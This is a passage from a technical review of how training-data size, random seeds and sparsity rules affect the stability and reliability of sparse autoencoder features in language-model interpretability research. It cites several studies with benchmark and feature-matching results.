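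A high dead rate also raises the effective ratio of examples to features, because dead features learn nothing from the data. Tripling the width in Naihin and Stambler's experiment increased the number of live features only from about 3,700 to 5,200. A dictionary of 16,384 features trained on 10,000 vectors has 0.61 examples per feature. But if 80 per cent of the features are dead, only about 3,300 are live, and training examples outnumber live features by about three to one.

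## Language-model dictionaries trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens

A feature that fires regularly can still be unreliable if more training data would have changed it. In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues measured how much features change by training SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens of web text and comparing the three smaller runs with the largest.

The activation vectors came from one layer in each of three language models: Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. Besides ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, the study included JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka BatchTopK, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The dictionaries had 16,384 or 65,536 features, except those for Qwen3-8B, which all had 65,536.

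Features never outnumbered training examples in these experiments. Even the smallest training set, 5 million tokens, had about 305 tokens per feature for the smaller dictionaries and 76 for the larger ones. At k = 80, each feature would fire on average about 24,400 times in the smaller dictionaries and 6,100 times in the larger ones.

The 5 million tokens were also more varied than a corpus of that size would be. Ghosh and colleagues drew them from a stream of 500 million tokens, keeping a random 1 per cent of the vectors each time new text came in. Gemma read passages of 1,024 tokens, so the sample includes roughly ten tokens from each of about 490,000 passages, whereas 5 million consecutive tokens would cover only 4,900 passages. By the survey formula for clustered samples, with a correlation of 0.1 within passages, the scattered tokens are equivalent to about 2.6 million independent ones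 and the consecutive tokens to about 48,000, or three per feature in the smaller dictionary. The results at 5 million tokens are therefore probably too optimistic for anyone whose whole corpus is that small.

### Benchmark scores settle early

The scores come from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations for comparing SAEs. The table shows scores for one Gemma BatchTopK dictionary with 16,384 features and k = 80. Higher scores are better in every row.

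| What the score measures | 5M | 25M | 50M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered: the model's predictions survive when reconstructions replace its activations | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Sparse probing: a single feature identifies a given concept | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
| Absence of absorption: other features do not take over part of a concept's main feature | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.907 |
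| AutoInterp: a language model's description of a feature predicts where it fires | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| Spurious correlation removal: deleting a few features removes an unwanted cue | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.356 | 0.354 |
| Targeted probe perturbation: deleting features for one class leaves other classes alone | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL: an intervention changes one attribute and preserves others | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
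| Unlearning: suppressing features removes knowledge of one subject only | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 |

Loss recovered is the only metric that improves steadily. Its shortfall from the maximum score of 1 drops from 2.1 to 1.3 per cent, so the 5-million-token dictionary loses about 60 per cent more of the model's predictive performance than the reference dictionary. Most of that difference is gone by 25 million tokens.

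The other scores move up and down without a trend. The sparse probing score drops by 0.058 between 25 and 50 million tokens, which is more than the difference between 5 and 500 million. Variation between individual runs could easily account for this. Ghosh and colleagues also ran paired tests across dictionary widths and sparsity settings, but Gemma's BatchTopK dictionaries provide only four pairs, so a non-significant difference there is weak evidence that two token budgets are equally good.

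Across twelve pairs of Gemma ReLU dictionaries, one score got clearly worse with more data. The absorption score was 0.098 lower at 500 million tokens than at 5 million. The larger runs may still have minimised their loss at least as well as the smaller ones. A dictionary can lower its sparsity penalty by merging a general feature into a specific one, as in the earlier example where one feature occurs only with the other, and a better-trained dictionary may do this more.

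### Feature directions take longer

Ghosh and colleagues compared each smaller run with the reference using Paulo and Belrose's one-to-one matching. They report how often the encoder and decoder matchings give a feature the same partner (counterpart agreement), and how often the cosine is also above 0.7 in both (a strict match). In the Gemma BatchTopK dictionary, strict matches rose from 2.2 per cent of features at 5 million tokens to 16.9 per cent at 25 million and 28.9 per cent at 50 million.

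| Model and SAE type | Same partner, 5M | Same partner, 50M | Strict match, 5M | Strict match, 25M | Strict match, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 76.2% | 85.3% | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 66.6% | 83.5% | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 69.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 66.1% | 84.7% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 73.9% | 79.9% | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
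| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 47.2% | 69.4% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Gemma's BatchTopK dictionary can have 66.6 per cent agreement but only 2.2 per cent strict matches because agreement requires no minimum similarity. At 5 million tokens, the average cosine between matched decoder directions was 0.454. The best of 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.08, so a partner at 0.454 is easy to identify in both matchings. But the two directions are still 63 degrees apart, and one accounts for only 21 per cent of the other's squared length.

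The two matchings can also agree without any learning. If every feature's encoder and decoder directions were identical, the matchings would be the same calculation and agree on every feature, even for two unrelated random dictionaries. SAE training often starts with the two directions equal. Measuring agreement for random or untrained dictionaries would show how much of the 66.6 per cent reflects learning.

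Of three example pairs from Gemma's ReLU dictionaries, only the pair with the highest mean cosine, between 0.8 and 1, contained similar features. Both responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs. In a pair between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the 5-million-token dictionary responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In the pair below 0.2, one feature's description centred on the word "average" and the other's on mathematical formatting.

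### When more data should bring the features together

Ghosh and colleagues prove, under four assumptions, that a dictionary trained on N vectors and one trained on a fixed random fraction of them, such as 1 per cent, converge as N grows without limit. Their encoder directions converge, apart from their order, and so do their decoder directions.

The theorem assumes that both runs minimise the same loss over the same distribution of vectors, which random sampling ensures. It also assumes that the average loss on the sample approaches the population loss for all possible dictionaries at once. The second assumption is plausible with enough varied text, but the generalization bounds discussed earlier are useful only with thousands of examples per feature.

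The optimisation assumption is more doubtful. It requires training to come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss on its sample, but gradient descent on an SAE can get stuck in a local minimum. The identifiability assumption, that all the best dictionaries contain the same features, is doubtful too. For instance, if a model spreads a concept evenly around a circle, rotating all the features that tile the circle gives a different dictionary with the same loss.

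Dictionaries trained on the same data from different random seeds share only some of their features, which suggests that at least one of these last two assumptions fails at ordinary data sizes. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports that TopK SAEs can reach high consistency with suitable training choices. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it cannot be used to predict how many features should match at 5 million tokens.

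### How many updates did the small runs receive?

The match rates would be easier to interpret if the runs differed only in their data. Ghosh and colleagues state that they used the same number of optimisation steps for every budget and used each selected vector once. Their appendix gives a batch size of 2,048 for all configurations. These three statements cannot all be literally true. At that batch size, one pass over 500 million tokens takes about 244,000 steps, and one pass over 5 million takes about 2,400. Spreading 5 million tokens over 244,000 steps would leave about 20 vectors per batch.

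A run of 2,400 steps would also end before the sparsity warm-up, which raises the sparsity penalty to its full value over 5,000 steps. However, the sparsity of the trained ReLU dictionaries suggests that the warm-up did finish. If the penalty rises linearly, a run at the strongest setting, 0.06, would have reached only about 0.03 after 2,400 steps. Dictionaries trained with a penalty of 0.03 had about 270 active features, but the 16,384-feature Gemma dictionary trained at 0.06 had an average of 83.4 after 5 million tokens and 84.0 after 500 million.

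The small runs probably used smaller batches, repeated their data or shortened the warm-up. Repeating the data would isolate the effect of having fewer distinct tokens. Smaller batches would keep the number of updates equal but make each one noisier. With a shortened warm-up and only 2,400 updates, the 2.2 per cent match rate could be largely a result of undertraining.

The runs also appear to have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). Feature order is arbitrary, so the chance of two such matches in three pairs is about one in 90 million for unrelated dictionaries of 16,384 features. One of the two is the pair with a cosine below 0.2 and different descriptions. The matching may have paired those features because both kept some of the same starting direction.

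Starting both runs from the same weights could also raise the number of strict matches. If a feature died early in both runs, its weights would stay nearly the same in each, and it would count as a match although neither run had learned it. This might help explain why ReLU dictionaries matched so much better than BatchTopK ones at 5 million tokens, since the appendix lists an auxiliary loss for dead features in the BatchTopK runs but not in the ReLU runs.

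The distribution of cosines fits this explanation. For Qwen3-8B at 5 million tokens, about a third of features had cosines above 0.3 with either SAE type. Of those, 56 per cent of the ReLU features were also above 0.7, compared with 3 per cent of the BatchTopK features. However, a group of very common features that both runs learned well would produce a similar pattern, and Ghosh and colleagues do not report dead features. Comparing each matched feature with its starting weights would distinguish the two explanations.

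The study also includes only one 500-million-token run, so it is unclear how close the 28.9 per cent match rate is to the highest rate two fully trained dictionaries could reach.

### Undertraining or too few distinct tokens?

*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) separates the two causes by varying the number of distinct tokens and the amount of training independently. Its BatchTopK dictionaries had about 16,000 to 128,000 features, with k = 32, and were trained on Llama 3.1 8B. Each run processed 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion vectors in total, either all distinct or repeated from a smaller set. The table shows the share of variance that the smallest dictionary explained on held-out text.

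| Distinct tokens | Passes | Vectors processed | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 128 | 128 million | 0.580 |
| 128 million | 1 | 128 million | 0.639 |
| 20 million | 64 | 1.28 billion | at least 0.648 |
| Best result at any number | varies | 1.28 billion | 0.653 |

The first two runs had the same number of updates, so the difference of 0.059 comes from the shortage of distinct tokens. The 20-million-token run did better than the 128-million-token run because it trained ten times longer. A dictionary trained on one pass through 128 million tokens is therefore undertrained, even though it has plenty of data for its size.

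At the largest training budget, the number of distinct tokens needed to come within 0.005 of the best result doubled each time the dictionary doubled in size, rising from 20 million to 160 million. That is about 1,200 tokens, or 39,000 firings, per feature at every dictionary size. The figure depends on the tolerance and the text. With 32,000 features and half the training budget, the requirement was 40 million tokens for web text and Python code but 80 million for mathematical text. Halving the tolerance doubled the requirement for web text. Each result comes from a single run.

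The early plateau in the Gemma scores fits this estimate, although the models and values of k differ. With 16,384 features, 5 million tokens is about 300 per feature, well below 1,200, and 25 million is about 1,500. An earlier experiment in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) also fits. It trained 46,080 features on 400,000 passages of GPT-2 activations, or about 8,900 tokens per feature, and doubling the number of passages brought no noticeable improvement.

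Koriagin and colleagues also fitted a formula for how much repetition is worth. If U distinct tokens are repeated R times after the first pass, they count as

N_eff = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

fresh tokens. The constant R* sets how quickly the benefit of repetition fades. It is about 24 for their smallest dictionary and 8 for their largest. However long training lasts, N_eff cannot exceed U(1 + R*), so 10 million distinct tokens are worth at most about 250 million fresh ones for the smallest dictionary and 90 million for the largest. Larger dictionaries thus need more distinct data and get less out of repeating it.

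Repeating the training data cannot add a pattern that is missing from it. A feature that fires on one token in 10 million has a 61 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 5 million independent tokens, and a 0.7 per cent chance with 50 million.

These experiments measured reconstruction and benchmark scores but did not match features between dictionaries. Longer training also affected feature directions in Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, which trained TopK dictionaries on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20, when dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their average best-match cosine similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. A dictionary may therefore need much more training for its features to settle after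 reconstruction has stopped improving.

Liu also found that resampling dead features during training raised agreement only temporarily. The average cosine jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level reached without resampling. Like shared starting weights, a shared resampling procedure can make two dictionaries look alike before they have learned the same features.

Applying both designs to feature matching would require three more dictionaries with the same starting weights and batch size. The first would train on 5 million tokens once, the second on the same tokens 100 times, and the third on 500 million different tokens once. If the second matched the third much better than the first did, undertraining would explain much of the low match rate. If it matched no better, the shortage of distinct tokens would be the more likely cause.

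### Random or widely spaced samples?

When a researcher can keep only some of the available vectors, the choice of vectors matters as well. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the vector farthest from those already selected. This seems a good way to include rare patterns in a small sample, but it favours long vectors. The squared distance between x and y is

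‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y

so an unusually long vector tends to be far from everything else. In Gemma, the vectors that farthest-point sampling chose for the 5-million-token budget were 28.8 per cent longer than average. Random sampling left the average unchanged.

Farthest-point sampling gave worse reconstruction than random sampling. In the Gemma BatchTopK dictionary with 16,384 features and k = 80, loss recovered at 5 million tokens was 0.951 with farthest-point sampling and 0.979 with random sampling, so the shortfall from full recovery was more than twice as large. Random sampling was also better at removing spurious correlations, but farthest-point sampling gave higher AutoInterp scores in 79 per cent of matched comparisons.

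That advantage may come partly from sparsity. On the evaluation data, the farthest-point dictionary had 51 active features per vector, while the random one had 80. A BatchTopK SAE normally applies a fixed threshold after training, and training on longer vectors probably sets it too high for ordinary ones. Sparser dictionaries tend to get better AutoInterp scores. Among the 16,384-feature ReLU dictionaries trained on 500 million Gemma tokens, the score rose from 0.712 with about 1,290 active features to 0.849 with 84. A fair test of whether farthest-point sampling produces clearer features would compare dictionaries with equal sparsity.

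Farthest-point sampling also violates the first assumption of the alignment theorem, because it changes the distribution of the training vectors. Even with unlimited data, a dictionary trained this way could converge to different features from one trained on a random sample.

### Approaching one example per feature

None of these language-model experiments used fewer distinct vectors than features. Koriagin and colleagues came closest, training their largest dictionary, with about 128,000 features, on as few as 1 million tokens, or roughly eight per feature. For 1 million distinct tokens, they give exact results only up to 64,000 features, or about 16 tokens per feature. With that many distinct tokens, a larger dictionary brought little or no benefit. Doubling from 16,000 to 32,000 features raised the explained variance by 0.007, compared with 0.022 when all 128 million tokens were distinct.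 Doubling again, to 64,000, lowered it by 0.001.

Their formula is not useful for predicting what happens below one example per feature. Extrapolated to 10,000 tokens, a hundredth of the smallest sample used in the fit, it gives an explained variance of at most −0.18 for 16,000 features, which is worse than always predicting the average vector.

A dictionary for brain recordings has more features than training examples if each person counts as one example. The model card *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations* describes 4,096 features trained for 30 epochs on 499,000 vectors from BrainLM, a model of brain activity. That is 122 vectors per feature, but the vectors come from 656 people, or 0.16 people per feature. The dictionary left 8.1 per cent of the variance unexplained on validation data, and 3,781 of its features were alive.

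The low error shows that the dictionary did not just copy its training vectors, but some features could still be specific to one person. Counting how many of the 656 people activate each feature would reveal any such features. The developers also held out 280 other people from training, and a feature that fires on none of them would be suspect.

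## Ninety-six dictionaries from one dataset: which features return with a new random seed

Dictionaries can differ even when trained on identical data. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. With 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of features had a match in the other dictionary under their strict rule. With 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, 42 per cent did, even though there were 8 billion training tokens, or about 244,000 per feature.

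They then trained seven more Pythia dictionaries. About 35 per cent of one dictionary's features matched no feature in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many seeds they added. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1, yet its cosine similarity with the feature it was paired with was only 0.10.

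### A reappearance probability for each feature

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained enough dictionaries to measure the stability of single features. They used 96 seeds on the same billion tokens of web text, again in the same order. Each TopK dictionary had 16,384 features for layer 7 of GPT-2, with k = 64, which gives about 61,000 examples and 3.9 million firings per feature. They took one dictionary as the anchor and estimated the reappearance probability of its feature i as

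p̂ᵢ = (number of other dictionaries with a feature at cosine 0.7 or more to feature i) / 95

A feature with a match in 76 of the other 95 dictionaries has a p̂ of 0.8. The mean p̂ was about 0.75, so on average two of these dictionaries share about three-quarters of their features. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, but the matching rule here compares only decoder directions, and the models and layers also differ.

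The average describes few features well because the distribution has two peaks, one for features that return almost every time and a smaller one for features that almost never do. If every feature had the same 75 per cent chance of returning, nearly all would have matches in 58 to 84 of the other dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 (91 or more matches) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer). In one set of results, 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent unstable. In another set, for apparently identical settings, the figures were 45 and 8 per cent.

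Unstable features fired on 0.18 per cent of held-out tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44 per cent. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 per cent respectively. A typical unstable feature responded to words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar negations. GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone.

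Unstable features also matter less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen features to zero, removing four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features fire less often. The stable features still accounted for much more of the explained variance and of the model's ability to predict the next token. On average, four unstable features together fire 1.6 times as often as one stable feature, so rarity does not explain the difference. Activation strength may explain part of it, because very strong activations were more common among stable features.

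### Different directions in the same plane

A feature can fail to return even though the new dictionary covers the same part of the activation space. Suppose some of the data lie in a plane. Dictionary A has three features there, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and dictionary B has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts, a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match. Yet either dictionary can build any point in the plane from two features. The point (0, 1) is

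0.58a₁ + 1.15a₂ in A, and 1.15b₁ + 0.58b₂ in B

If the data are spread evenly around the plane, rotating the three features together within it doesn't change the loss, as with the tiled circle earlier, so the starting weights determine which rotation training reaches. The individual directions therefore change with the seed, but they span the same plane every time.

To look for this in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features. These directions captured another dictionary's unstable features almost as well as that dictionary's own main directions did. A classifier trained on one dictionary to recognise unstable features by their directions worked about equally well on another.

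However, the shared subspace is much larger than a plane. The unstable features had an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 dimensions (59 to 65 per cent), compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. A fixed subspace of 500 dimensions contains 65 per cent of a random vector's squared length on average, so some overlap would occur by chance.

A synthetic test shows that the mechanism can produce instability. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 true features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of those features in a single plane. The other 80 returned with nearly every seed, while the learned features assigned to the 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. This case is more complicated than the three-feature example. Four features evenly spaced around a plane would put a match within 45 degrees of every direction in it, so the learned features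 must have bunched together or pointed partly out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

### Stability at different training budgets

More training makes dictionaries agree more, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell early and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

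Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, followed dictionaries from three random seeds from 50 million to 1 billion tokens. The TopK dictionaries had 8,192 features for a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70M, and they counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other dictionaries. At k = 64 and k = 128, the stable share rose along an S-shaped curve to 64 and 56 per cent respectively. At k = 256, it stayed near zero and ended at 3.4 per cent.

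Dead features explain only part of that failure. At k = 256, 69 per cent of features never fired, but even among the live features only about 16 per cent were stable. With half as many active features as dimensions, sparsity does little to restrict how the dictionary can rebuild a vector, so many different dictionaries may do about equally well.

In both studies, the number of updates rose with the number of tokens. The 50-million-token checkpoint came after only about 1,500 updates, so the early part of the S-curve may reflect short training more than scarce data. Even at that checkpoint, the dictionary had trained on about 6,100 examples per feature.

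### Predicting stability from one run

Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single dictionary which features would return. They gave a logistic regression six statistics for each feature: how often it fires, how strongly it fires, how much the reconstruction error rises without it, the length of its encoder row, its encoder threshold, and its neighbor crowding. Neighbor crowding is the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary.

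They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one, where 0.5 is chance. At k = 64 and 1 billion tokens, all six statistics together reached 0.869. Crowding alone reached 0.816, and firing frequency alone reached 0.610.

Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every seed would find an isolated direction and a crowded region would leave room for rotation. Stable features and their matches fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. This suggests that crowded features were not matching unrelated neighbours by accident, and Lim and colleagues take it as evidence that a match is not just some nearby direction in a shared subspace. The test covered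 only stable features, so unstable ones could still be rotated versions of each other.

The scores apply to fairly clear cases, because Lim and colleagues left out features that matched in only one of the two other dictionaries and those that fired on fewer than about one token in 13,000. The classifier also transferred poorly between training budgets, reaching only 0.697 when fitted at 50 million tokens and applied at 1 billion. A researcher with a small corpus would therefore need to check the classifier against several seeds at that corpus size. Crowding might even be misleading there, because datapoint features copied from near-identical passages would also be crowded.

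### Why features fail to return

Rare features may differ across seeds because they fire too seldom for training to determine their directions. Song and colleagues compared TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features, trained on Pythia-160M activations from 500 million tokens, and found that common features agreed better across seeds. The second column uses the firing rates to estimate how many times the features fired during training.

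| Firings per million tokens | Firings in training | Features | Average cosine with partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 50 to 1,200 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 1,200 to 27,000 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 27,000 to 600,000 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 600,000 to 13 million | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 13 million to 300 million | 33 | 0.96 |

Rarity cannot fully explain why some features are unstable. The average unstable feature in the GPT-2 study had a firing rate of 0.18 per cent, which amounts to about 1.8 million firings in training. In the Pythia-70M study, live features at k = 256 fired about 13 times as often as those at k = 64 but were far less stable. If rarity matters, shrinking the dataset should destabilise the rarest features first. The running example of 10,000 vectors, with about 20 firings per feature, falls below the first row of the table.

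Ambiguity about the basis, as in the plane, better explains why some features fire often and still do not return. Spare features add another kind of ambiguity. When Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 features on synthetic data with 80 true ones, the best-matching learned features had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but features from dictionaries with different seeds averaged only 0.77 with each other. The first average covers only the best 80 features and the second covers all 160, so the spare ones probably account for much of the gap. As the number of training vectors falls towards the number of features, more dictionaries fit the data equally well, so this ambiguity should spread from a minority of features to most of them, although the subspaces could still return.

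The sparsity rule has the most direct evidence, because Gerasimov and colleagues varied it on the same layer with the same dictionary size.

| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
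| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

They attribute much of the instability to TopK's hard limit on the number of active features. The lack of a penalty may matter more, since raising k loosens the limit yet makes the dictionary less stable. In the plane example, if many vectors point along (1, 0), an L1 penalty breaks the tie in favor of dictionary A, because A represents such a vector with a total strength of 1 and B with a total strength of 2.

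Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with TopK more consistent than ReLU. Their ReLU dictionary had many features that rarely or never fired, which may explain part of the conflict, since there is no reason for dead features to match across seeds. For each SAE type, they also chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, so their average cosine of 0.80 for TopK is close to a best case.

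When features outnumber training examples, an L1 penalty favours the dictionary that copies its training vectors. If training finds that dictionary, every seed will produce the same features. TopK does not favour that dictionary, so its features should become less stable from seed to seed.

Optimisation is the remaining candidate. Paulo and Belrose blame the many local minima of the SAE loss, since different seeds can end up in different minima. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) tracked two TopK dictionaries with 4,096 features throughout training. The average distance (1 minus the cosine) from a feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary fell steadily to about 0.17 after 50 million tokens. Some disagreement is therefore due to unfinished training, but the plateau at 10 billion tokens in the GPT-2 study suggests that longer training will not remove all of it.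 If only the number of updates mattered, a small dataset repeated many times would give the same stability as a large one, but none of these studies varied the number of updates and the dataset size separately.

### Stable features can still be wrong

Comparing seeds does help detect one kind of false feature, the kind found in a model that has learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across seeds, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. But if every run uses the same data, comparing seeds cannot detect features that are artefacts of that data.

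A rough model shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and fires on n training vectors. Each vector also contains unrelated material with squared length s, pointing in a random direction. If training estimates the feature by averaging the n vectors, the unrelated part of the average has squared length s/n. The expected similarities are then roughly

cosine with the true feature = 1/√(1 + s/n)

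cosine between estimates from two separate datasets = 1/(1 + s/n)

If a feature fires 20 times, each time alongside 31 other active features of strength 1, the average of those 20 vectors has a cosine of 0.63 with the true feature, and averages from two independent samples have a cosine of 0.39 with each other. Two seeds that average the same 20 vectors get the same result, so their cosine is 1. An SAE can do better than plain averaging because it also models the other features, but any error that comes from the sample can still recur across seeds.

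Other artefacts recur for similar reasons. When a passage is repeated throughout the corpus, dictionaries trained from every seed can learn the same datapoint feature. The altered dictionary discussed earlier, which merges two features that often occur together, has a lower L1 penalty than the true one, so the penalty favours it whatever the seed.

Changing the data as well as the seed is a stronger test. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found similar instability when they perturbed 5 or 10 per cent of an image dataset, but their runs still shared most of the data. With a small corpus, a researcher could divide the documents into two halves and train several seeds on each. A feature that recurs across seeds in one half but never appears in the other probably depends on particular documents. Splitting by token would not work, because both halves would contain pieces of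 the same documents. A genuine but rare feature could also fail the test, because each dictionary would be trained on only half the data.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside the rates of dead and duplicated features. It also recommends presenting SAE features as one of several valid approximate decompositions, and using interventions, such as removing a feature and checking whether the corresponding concept disappears from the model's responses.

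### Pooling, anchoring and aligning

Pooling dictionaries from several seeds is the most direct way to get a more stable dictionary. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) averages the reconstructions of SAEs that differ only in their starting weights. This keeps every feature, so eight dictionaries of 16,384 features become one dictionary of about 131,000 features, with an eighth as many examples per feature.

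Gerasimov and colleagues kept the dictionary size fixed. They pooled the features of several dictionaries, dropped any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, and initialized a new dictionary with the 16,384 remaining features that had the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. It scored slightly higher on sparse probing and automatic interpretation and slightly lower on two tests that involve deleting features.

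Each run takes little compute on a small dataset, which makes pooling runs more practical. But selecting the most reproducible features also favours any artefact that appears with every seed. Training each dictionary on a different random sample of documents would help with this. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* avoids such resampling partly because it takes too much memory and storage with millions or billions of examples, but that isn't a problem with a few thousand texts.

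Archetypal SAEs require each feature to be a weighted average of fixed reference points derived from the data, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For example, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) give (0.5, 1.5). Fel and colleagues used 32,000 cluster centres as reference points. They also tested a relaxed version that lets features move slightly away from the averages. For the image model DINOv2, the relaxed version had an average matched cosine of 0.927 across seeds, compared with 0.542 for TopK, and explained almost the same amount of variance.

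Brzozowski and Chung showed that this comparison was unfair. Every archetypal run started from the same cluster centres, so the decoders were identical before training began. When each run started from random weights instead, the distance between archetypal dictionaries fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens of training, while ordinary TopK reached 0.17. When ordinary TopK also started from the cluster centres, it was more stable than the archetypal version. They tested only one language-model layer and one class of images, without tuning the settings, so the constraint might still help elsewhere.

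Fel and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on seeds. They made datasets of 2,000 images, each a collage of four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and gave the dictionary one feature per object. For DINOv2, the dictionary's best single feature for each object detected it with an average accuracy of 95 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for TopK. If the objects are equally common, always answering "absent" would score between 56 and 80 per cent, so the TopK result is less impressive than it looks. These datasets had at least 100 images per feature.

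Anchoring could make memorisation worse when there are fewer training examples than features. With 10,000 training vectors and 16,384 features, there can be at most 10,000 distinct cluster centres, so the reference points could simply be the training vectors, and the dictionary would start as a copy of them. Fel and colleagues also treat closeness to real data points as desirable, and a dictionary that copied the data would score perfectly on that measure.

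Aligned training takes a different approach and links each feature's encoder to its decoder. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require the dot product of the encoder row v and the decoder direction u to equal 1. If a feature alone is to reconstruct a vector that points along u, with no thresholds or offsets, this must hold. The method learns an unrestricted vector q and computes

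v = q + αu, where α = (1 − u·q)/‖u‖²

For u = (1, 0) and q = (0.2, 0.5), α is 0.8 and v is (1, 0.5), whose dot product with u is 1. The constraint leaves fewer ways for the encoder and decoder to vary between runs.

Aligned TopK dictionaries agreed better across seeds than ordinary ones throughout training, in a test with 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B and 50 million tokens (about 760 per feature). The method also cut dead features to near zero, which may explain some of the gain in stability. It adds no settings to tune and needs no extra runs, so it takes less work and compute than the other remedies. It does not prevent memorisation, because every feature in the copying dictionary already meets the constraint, with an encoder row that equals the decoder direction and has length 1.

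## Textbooks, clinical questions and debates: dictionaries for narrow corpora

A dictionary trained on general text often lacks features for specialised subjects, because a feature for a rare concept does little to lower the average loss. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic, whose model Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, although a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

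A researcher with a small corpus on one subject can train a new dictionary on it, or fine-tune a general dictionary by continuing its training on the new text. A third option is to freeze the general dictionary and train a small residual dictionary to predict its error, x − x̂, where x̂ is the general dictionary's reconstruction of x. Adding the predicted error to x̂ gives the final reconstruction.

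### Textbooks on a single subject

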